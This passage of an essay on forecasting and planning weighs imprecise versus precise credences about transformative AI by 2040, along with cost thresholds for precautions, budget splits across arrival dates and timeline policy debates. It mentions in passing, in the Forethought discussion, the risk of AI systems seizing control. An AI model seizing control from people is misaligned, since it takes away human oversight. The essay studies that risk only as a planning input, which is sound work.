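In the second and third rows, the person takes the precise view. They are unsure which number the evidence supports, so they weight the possibilities and act on the mean. Spreading belief evenly across the range makes a figure between 10% and 20% about ten times as likely as one between 1% and 2%, while giving each doubling equal weight makes the two equally likely. People who say "about 5%, maybe 1%, maybe 20%" seem to be thinking in doublings, since 5% is five times 1% and 20% is four times 5%, but 5% is much closer to 1% in percentage points. If they are thinking in doublings, they shouldn't buy.

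Defenders of ranges see the difference between those two rows as support for their view. They argue that the evidence didn't settle whether the probability was 1% or 20%, and it doesn't settle how to weight them either, yet whether to buy depends on the weighting. Defenders of a single number can reply that some weightings are more sensible than others, and that a person who has to act today can't avoid using one, at least implicitly.

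The worst-result rule avoids weights by using only the top of the range. Someone with a range from 0.1% to 20% would buy the precaution, and so would someone with a range from 19% to 20%. Dana would buy it because her range reaches 12%, although either way of weighting her range gives an expected loss below 1. If she had stopped at 8%, she would refuse, so her decision under this rule depends heavily on a limit she found hard to place.

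Levi's rule allows Dana either choice. She could then decide on other grounds, such as a promise to her colleagues or a duty to people who depend on her. This seems reasonable for one precaution. But some people who try to do the most good over the very long run worry that, with wide enough ranges, almost every action is best under some probabilities within them, so their estimates give them no reason to prefer one action to another. A forum post that borrows Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses this worry on the grounds that credences should be single numbers. Disliking the conclusion is a poor reason to reject ranges, but Elga has a separate argument for single numbers.

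### Turning down a sure gain

Elga imagines someone whose credence in some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is the range from 10% to 80%. They learn that they will be offered Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. They care only about money, and their opinion about the rain won't change between the bets.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
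|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. A person with a single credence always takes at least one, because Bet A is attractive if that credence is below 60% and Bet B is attractive if it is above 40%. But a person who judges each bet separately by its worst expected result refuses both and gives up a certain $5. Levi's rule permits this. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do it, and concludes that perfectly rational people don't have ranges of credences.

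Similar bets exist for any range. For the range from 1% to 20%, one bet could win 15 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040 and lose 85 if it has. The other could lose 5 if it hasn't and win 95 if it has. Together they guarantee a gain of 10, but the worst expected result is −5 for the first bet, at a probability of 20%, and −4 for the second, at 1%.

Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all:

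- The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But if the evidence can't justify an exact probability, it is strange that it should justify exact betting odds.
- Refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to 60% to 80%, so that they then accept Bet B. But this changes their opinion about the rain without any evidence about the rain. In the same way, putting on a rain poncho would have to make people more confident that it will rain.
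- The person could plan to accept Bet B when they refuse Bet A. But Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered them Bet A, and they care only about money, so Elga sees no reason for the plan to bind them.
- Each refusal could be rational while the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga makes the same objection, that the person's past refusal changes nothing they care about.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people whose beliefs are ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also dispute Elga's argument and defend the worst-result rule in particular.

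A person who follows that rule will take both bets if they look ahead. Once they hold Bet A, refusing Bet B leaves them with a worst expected result of −$5, while accepting it guarantees +$5, so they will accept it. They can foresee this when offered Bet A, so taking Bet A is worth a certain $5. If they refused Bet A, they would also refuse Bet B on its own and end up with nothing. Levi's rule doesn't guarantee that they take both bets, because it still permits a refusal at each step.

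Elga's argument is therefore stronger against permissive rules than against ranges in general. Still, people who use ranges should judge related choices together. Otherwise, someone might refuse to prepare for early AI because it may never come, and also refuse a long project because AI may make it pointless, even though doing both would be better than doing neither whatever happens.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

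Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further than the defenders of ranges. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable model or a good record, and that none of these is available for human extinction from AI. They are equally doubtful that past events are any guide to the chance of developing superintelligent AI. Much of their argument therefore also applies to "5% by 2040".

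They think a good record wouldn't help because overestimates of rare events are hard to detect. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing that the perfect forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. Checking only the second forecaster's 1% forecasts would be quicker. Those events would have an average chance of 0.5%, so about 10 in 2,000 should happen instead of 20. But nobody has 2,000 resolved forecasts about anything like transformative AI.

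Their objection is mainly political. They believe a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number nobody can explain isn't one. They don't object to forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, but warn about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

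The usual reply is that a government that declines to give a number will still act on one, and that leaving it unstated only makes it harder to criticise. For example, a government that refuses a precaution costing 1 that would prevent a loss of 12 acts as if the chance of that loss were below 8.3%. A critic who works for Metaculus noted that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk, and that they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. The critic asked how much the risk would increase and what the range was.

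This reply is right about the precaution but claims a little too much. Refusing the precaution shows at most that the government's estimate is below 8.3%, and it doesn't show even that if the government had other reasons to refuse. The government might think the chance was 15% and still hesitate to impose heavy burdens on people who reasonably disagree. In that case it should say so, because its objection would be about fairness, and better forecasts might not remove it.

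Some policies can be justified without a number. Narayanan and Kapoor favour those that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. If the precaution cost 0.1 instead of 1, it would be worth taking at every probability from 1% to 20%. But for expensive policies, the decision under this standard depends on the bottom of the range, just as it depends on the top under the worst-result rule. A reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which makes sense when a policy would limit someone's freedom. It is less convincing when the policy is an emergency plan or a research budget.

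### Saying "about 5%"

On the precise view, a person who says "about 5%" should mean the average of the figures they might reach with more thought, weighted by how likely they are to reach each one. Many people probably give something closer to the median. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules reward the mean, while the median may better match what we intuitively call a person's true belief. If the figure is equally likely to fall within any doubling between 1% and 20%, the median is 4.5% and the mean is 6.3%. On this view, the person should also say how far they expect the figure to move, and be willing to act on the figure when there's no time to learn more.

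Someone who takes the imprecise view shouldn't offer 5% as their credence. They should give both ends of the range, explain why they exclude the numbers outside it, and say how they would decide when different numbers inside it favor different choices. They will also find it harder to show that they forecast well. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for ranges, so no score can guarantee that a forecaster's honest range is their single best report.

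A forecaster who says "somewhere between 3% and 12%" could hold either the precise or the imprecise view. On the precise view, Dana could say "6%, and with another month of work I'd expect to end up between 3% and 12%". On the imprecise view, she could say "3% to 12%, and I can't narrow it down, so I'd pay for a precaution if it were worth having at 12%". Going by her advice, her colleagues would buy the precaution that costs 1 only in the second case.

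## When the difference between 1%, 5% and 50% changes a plan

When Baumann argued in 2018 for a probability of 1 to 2% instead of 10%, a commenter asked what anyone would do differently at the lower figure. The commenter also asked whether people's efforts to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth would depend on which of those figures was the chance of impact. Another reader replied that the probability has to matter at some point, because nobody would treat 0.01% and 90% alike. The reader added that someone who gives AI 1% and a pandemic 10% should have different priorities from someone who gives the reverse. The commenter agreed but still wanted an example of an AI strategy that made sense at 10% and not at 1%, and nobody in the exchange gave one.

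Examples are easy to construct for yes-or-no choices. But when people divide a budget or plan a career, a higher probability shifts the balance gradually.

### Yes-or-no choices

The precaution that cost 1 and prevented a loss of 12 was worth taking above a probability of 1 in 12. The same rule gives a threshold for any precaution:

threshold = cost ÷ loss avoided.

The table shows four invented precautions, each of which would prevent a loss of 100 if transformative AI arrives by 2040.

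| Cost | Threshold | At 1% | At 5% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Take | Take | Take | Take |
| 2 | 2% | Leave | Take | Take | Take |
| 8 | 8% | Leave | Leave | Take | Take |
| 30 | 30% | Leave | Leave | Leave | Take |

The precautions costing 2 and 8 are the kind of example the commenter wanted. The asteroid is a poor example because deflecting one that could flatten a country would cost far less than 1% of the damage, so it would be worth doing whether the chance of impact was 1% or 10%. One reader guessed that people who gave AGI a 10% chance within ten years would say that a 1 to 2% chance still justified their work. In effect, they would be claiming that the threshold for doing that work is below 1%.

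A more precise probability helps only near the threshold. Dana's range ran from 3% to 12%, so she could take the two cheapest precautions and refuse the most expensive without narrowing it. She would have a reason to narrow it only for the precaution costing 8.

The loss avoided is often harder to estimate than the probability. It includes only the damage that the precaution would prevent. If the precaution costing 8 has a one-in-four chance of working, it prevents 25 on average, and its threshold rises to 32%. Time spent deciding between 5% and 10% might therefore be better spent estimating whether the precaution works.

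### Why 5% is an ordinary risk

Some people are wary of acting on small probabilities because of a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises you an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think the stranger is to pay, a big enough promise makes the expected reward worth more than the wallet, yet hardly anyone thinks you should hand the wallet over. The case for preparing for transformative AI would be open to the same objection if it depended on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

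A probability of 5% isn't minute. Engineers and insurers in the United States plan for the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, or 13% over the 14 years to the end of 2040. A 5% chance of transformative AI by 2040 lies between that and the 2.8% chance of a "500-year flood" over the same period. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either, because at 5% the precaution costing 2 is worth taking to prevent a loss only 50 times as large.

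The objection has more force against one person's contribution. Suppose there is a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and a one-in-a-million chance that a particular donation prevents that catastrophe. The chance that the donation makes the difference is 5 in a billion. But one taxpayer's contribution to a flood barrier is also very unlikely to make the difference, and most people judge the barrier by what it does for the whole town. The probabilities are much less extreme for a government or a whole research field deciding how much to prepare.

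### Dividing a budget

Suppose a foundation has to divide a fixed budget between work that helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and work that helps only if it arrives later. Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds the same amount of value. A doubling of the early work is worth three times as much, if AI does arrive early, as a doubling of the late work is if AI arrives late. With a probability *p* of early arrival and a share *x* of the budget for early work, the part of the expected value that depends on the split is

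3*p* × ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *x*).

The best split is the one where moving a dollar either way gains nothing, so that 3*p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*). Solving for *x* gives

*x* = 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*).

The table shows the share for each probability and the loss, as a percentage of the budget, from planning on one figure when the foundation's evidence supports another. For example, planning on 5% when the evidence supports 10% is as harmful as splitting the budget correctly but losing 4.5% of it.

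| Planning on | Early share | Loss if 1% is right | Loss if 5% is right | Loss if 10% is right | Loss if 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0% | 10% | 29% | 88% |
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 0% | 4.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 25% | 17% | 4% | 0% | 42% |
| 50% | 75% | 71% | 57% | 42% | 0% |

Confusing 5% with 10% nearly doubles the early share but does little damage, because near the best split a dollar is worth almost as much on one side as on the other. The larger error of confusing 5% with 50% wastes most of the money. A foundation that can't choose between 1% and 10% can plan on 5% and lose no more than 7%, whichever is right.

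The factor of three is an assumption, and it affects the split as much as the probability does. The early share depends only on the product of that factor and the odds of early arrival, so raising the factor from one to three has the same effect as raising the probability from 5% to almost 14%. If early and late work were equally valuable, the factor would be one and the early share would equal the probability.

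Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to estimate how safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years compares with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. If returns are logarithmic, an extra unit of work adds ten times as much to a problem that receives a tenth as much work. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 makes early work about three times as valuable, despite its lower probability. Without the probability factor, the advantage is 15 to 1, much larger than the foundation assumes.

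His other model reverses the result, making late work about one and a half times as valuable. It assumes that work done today attracts more work later, so a project that enlarges a field by 1% leaves it 1% larger for good. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and took them as weak support for more work on early arrival. He also warned that swapping one colleague's guesses for another's could reverse the conclusion.

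The foundation's example also assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first dollar for each scenario extremely valuable, so the foundation always funds both. It assumes that no work helps in both scenarios. If some did, a wrong split would do less harm. Finally, it assumes that the foundation can't revise the split as news arrives and that nobody else is spending money on the problem.

Dropping the last assumption changes the advice for small donors. Suppose others have already spent $90 million, including $30 million on work for early arrival, and a donor has $10 million to add. The donor should bring the total as close as possible to the best split. Below a probability of 12.5%, the early work already has enough, so all $10 million should go to the late work. Above about 18%, it should all go to the early work. A donor unsure whether the probability is 5% or 10% would therefore make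 the same choice either way.

### When a better forecast is worth buying

A study that can't move the estimate across the threshold is useless for a yes-or-no choice. For a budget, even a small change in the estimate shifts the best split slightly, but only large changes make a study worth much. The table shows the most that the foundation, starting from 5%, should pay for a study that would replace that estimate with one of two figures before the foundation divides the money.

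| The study could end at | Chance of the higher figure | Worth up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3% or 7% | 50% | 1% of the budget |
| 1% or 10% | 44% | 6% of the budget |
| 1% or 50% | 8% | 18% of the budget |

Although the last study will probably only lower the estimate from 5% to 1%, it is the most valuable, mainly because it has a small chance of showing that the plan is badly wrong. This is a reason to prefer research that could show a forecaster's whole approach is mistaken over research that refines an estimate made with that approach.

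*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models how much better the best spending schedule is than spending at a constant rate. On its medium setting for difficulty, the best schedule is 39% better if the median date for AGI is 2030, 15% better if it is 2040 and 12% better if it is 2050. The gain therefore changes far more between 2030 and 2040 than between 2040 and 2050. The model represents other people's research poorly, especially if AGI is far away. One reader pointed out that it suits a funder who controls all spending on AI safety. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will react, which makes the problem a game that is much harder to solve.

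### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates rather than choose between early and late ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He says experts disagree so widely that anyone with a narrow range must think many equally informed people are mistaken.

Planning around a single date is also unwise. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term and finds a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later terms. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

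He warns governments against two responses to this uncertainty. The first is to assume whichever date they like because experts find many dates credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The second is to wait until the experts agree, which will probably not happen until AI is already transforming the world and only crude measures are left.

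Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival. A society can get the balance right without every person doing so. He would like some people to specialise in what is achievable this year and others to build things that take a decade.

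If transformative AI comes late, it will arrive in a different world. By 2035 the leading companies may have changed, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and voters may have strong opinions about AI. Ord therefore trusts plans less if they depend on the details of today's politics, and sees less reason to compromise one's values to please whoever is in power now.

Ord illustrates his case for slow projects with a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best option about half the time after allowing for AI. He also admits that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours immediate work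 and may matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

The table applies the same reasoning to other forecasts, assuming a constant yearly chance from the end of 2026.

| Chance by end of 2040 | AI arrives before a 5-year project pays off | AI arrives before a 10-year project pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 22% | 39% |

For anyone who puts the probability of transformative AI by 2040 between 1% and 10%, the risk that AI will overtake a slow project is minor, and smaller than the ordinary risk that the project fails. At 50%, a ten-year project has to be about 1.6 times as good as an equally costly one that delivers its benefits immediately.

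A career plan can stay the same at even higher probabilities. One forum essay gives the example of someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and achieve 40% more every year afterwards. If they achieve nothing while studying, they catch up seven years after starting the degree, because five years at 1.4 equal seven years at 1. Suppose that the work would stop being valuable whenever transformative AI arrived, and that the chance of its arriving is the same each year. The degree is then worth taking unless that chance is above about 15% a year, or roughly 90% by 2040. This calculation treats every working year as equally important, but someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made in 2028 would want to be working by then.

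### Whether early scenarios offer more leverage

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's argument but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. His main reason was leverage, the difference that a given amount of work makes if a scenario comes true. He argued that early scenarios are more neglected, more dangerous and easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that people think more practically about the near future. He expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, but work aimed at late arrival seemed less likely to help if AI came early. He also gave early arrival a high probability, which was a further reason to concentrate on it.

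Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes part of this. Forethought, which studies how society might handle advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts that the 2027 world is more neglected and has a higher risk of AI systems seizing control. But it estimates that if people avert a takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because power is less likely to end up with a handful of people. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

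Resources also grow with time. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2 to 6. In the note, which it describes as rough, Forethought concludes that researchers who can start at once have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI arrives in about two years, and funders if it arrives in closer to ten. Work on making the future go well in other ways has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away. Greenblatt had called this last kind of work the best argument against his own view.

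Choosing which arrival dates to plan for depends on the probability of each as well as the leverage. If someone gives transformative AI a 5% chance by 2040 and assumes the yearly chance is constant, they consider arrival between 2028 and 2040 about 12 times as likely as arrival in 2027. For them, work aimed at 2027 would need about 12 times the leverage of work aimed at the later years to be the better choice, and the differences Forethought describes are far smaller. Greenblatt's advice therefore suits people who share his probabilities much better than it suits someone at 5%.

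Elsewhere Greenblatt has written that moderate differences in timelines, such as a median of 6 years versus 15, matter little for deciding what to do. He thought it mattered more whether the chance of fully automated AI research within three years was 20% or 50%, and that it was worth arguing hard for very early dates when they looked likely. One reader added that the difference between a median of 10 years and one of 100 surely does matter.

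The foundation's formula supports him only partly, because medians and near-term chances usually move together. If the yearly chance is constant, a 6-year median implies a 29% chance within three years, and a 15-year median implies 13%. Suppose the foundation divides its money between arrival within three years and arrival after that, with the same factor of three. Planning on the 15-year median when the 6-year one is right costs 12% of the budget, compared with 19% for planning on a 20% chance within three years when 50% is right. The first mistake is smaller but not trivial, unless both forecasts give the same chance of arrival within three years.

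### Planning by the 10% date

The post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) proposes the simpler rule that people should treat the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as their deadline, rather than the median date, because AGI could cause human extinction. Combined forecasts from several sites put that date in 2026, so the post calls for an immediate worldwide pause. It compares this to a 10% chance that aliens will land this year, which would surely prompt more preparation than AI has.

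Commenters criticized the forecasts behind the date. One pointed out that a system can meet Metaculus's definition of "weakly general AI" by passing a Turing test, a test of language understanding and a school mathematics exam, and by learning an old video game, none of which is dangerous. The post's author replied that a single system has to do all four, which implies much wider abilities, but the commenter thought a developer could train one network on just those tasks. Another commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 0.01%, which would make the 10% date a long way off.

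More generally, the rule's 10% threshold is right only for precautions that cost a tenth of the loss they prevent. A cheap evacuation plan should be ready by the 1% date. A costly ban might have to wait until the probability reaches 30%, or might be justified immediately if it would prevent extinction. The post treats the downsides of a pause as small compared with extinction. Many of its critics would dispute this, and a probability estimate can't settle the disagreement.

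Early dates have a practical advantage over medians because they depend less on which curve is used. The four curves that fitted 5% by 2040 had medians ranging from about 2058 to 2215, but their 10% dates all fell between 2043 and 2055. So a person who can't estimate when transformative AI will probably have arrived may still be able to estimate when it becomes a serious possibility.

A deadline for preparing can be a bad public prediction. If well-calibrated forecasters give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by each such date, about nine out of ten of those dates will pass without it, and the public may conclude that the warnings were false. A commenter on Baumann's post feared this in 2018, and Ord worries that it will happen after 2027 because so many people have heard of the *AI 2027* scenario. When a reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying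 that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

Cotton-Barratt noted that the prospect of hindsight also puts people off preparing. Even if 1% is a sensible estimate today, in most of the worlds where AI doesn't come soon, the chance will later seem to have been practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to give twenty years to work that will probably look like a waste afterwards. Ord makes a similar point about people who avoid slow projects for fear of feeling foolish if AI overtakes them. In both cases, the fear can lead people to reject a good plan because it will probably fail.

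### Whether to stop debating timelines

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, thinks people should talk much less about timelines. She argues that the risk has been too high for years and that a strong plan shouldn't change with every new model. She has seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029, as if work still in progress at the median date counted for nothing, and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out worse. In her view, they should choose something that makes sense on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause.

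Her description of the mistake agrees with Ord's, and someone whose estimate is 5% has even less reason to make it. But a plan that makes sense at every probability from 1% to 50% has a threshold below 1%. Whether a pause is such a plan depends on its downsides and whether it would work, and its opponents question both.

One critic replied that timelines also help to persuade people outside the field, including in governments, who would otherwise attend to other problems. The PauseAI leader thought forecasts persuade people badly, because they cause panic and invite quibbles about the numbers. Another defence, raised in the discussion of Greenblatt's view, was that a forecasting model is most useful when new facts appear, because people who have already worked out what they would believe can change their plans quickly.

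### Governments that can't agree on a number

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments use forecasts the way armed forces use scenarios. Defence planners may disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan, but they plan a response without waiting to agree. They ask whether the event is plausible, whether it would matter and whether it would need preparation. By this standard, a minister who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 5% and one who puts it at 50% can both support a plan for it.

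One review sorts policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and channels for international coordination are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if transformative AI may arrive soon, and a wait-and-see approach to employment makes sense only if it arrives late. Governments should say openly which of their policies depend on a date and review those policies as evidence comes in.

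Many policies can respond to events instead of forecasts. The review would base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do before companies release them. The government could wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages before helping workers, provided it has already built the means to deliver that help. Unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to set up, which would be too slow if many people suddenly lost their jobs.

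The review also proposes events that should make planners reconsider a late date for transformative AI, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. By April 2026, Greenblatt had already seen AI complete months-long programming projects, though mainly ones whose results were easy to check. People could disagree about whether this counts, which may be why the review also advises against letting such events change a plan automatically. AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little after any of them.

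Companies can plan in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that a broad range of dates is plausible, and that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks could arrive before 2030. It concludes that leading developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if such AI arrived early, even if they also pursue longer-term research.

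Sarma and colleagues note that early regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions that never happened. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. A government can use scenarios to identify what to prepare for, but it needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each.

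Even then, its ministers don't have to agree. Suppose a cabinet divides its budget like the foundation, and its members' estimates range from 1% to 50%. If it plans on 15%, it puts 35% of the money into early arrival, and the loss is at most 29% of the budget, whichever minister judged the evidence correctly. If it plans on 5%, the loss could be 62%.
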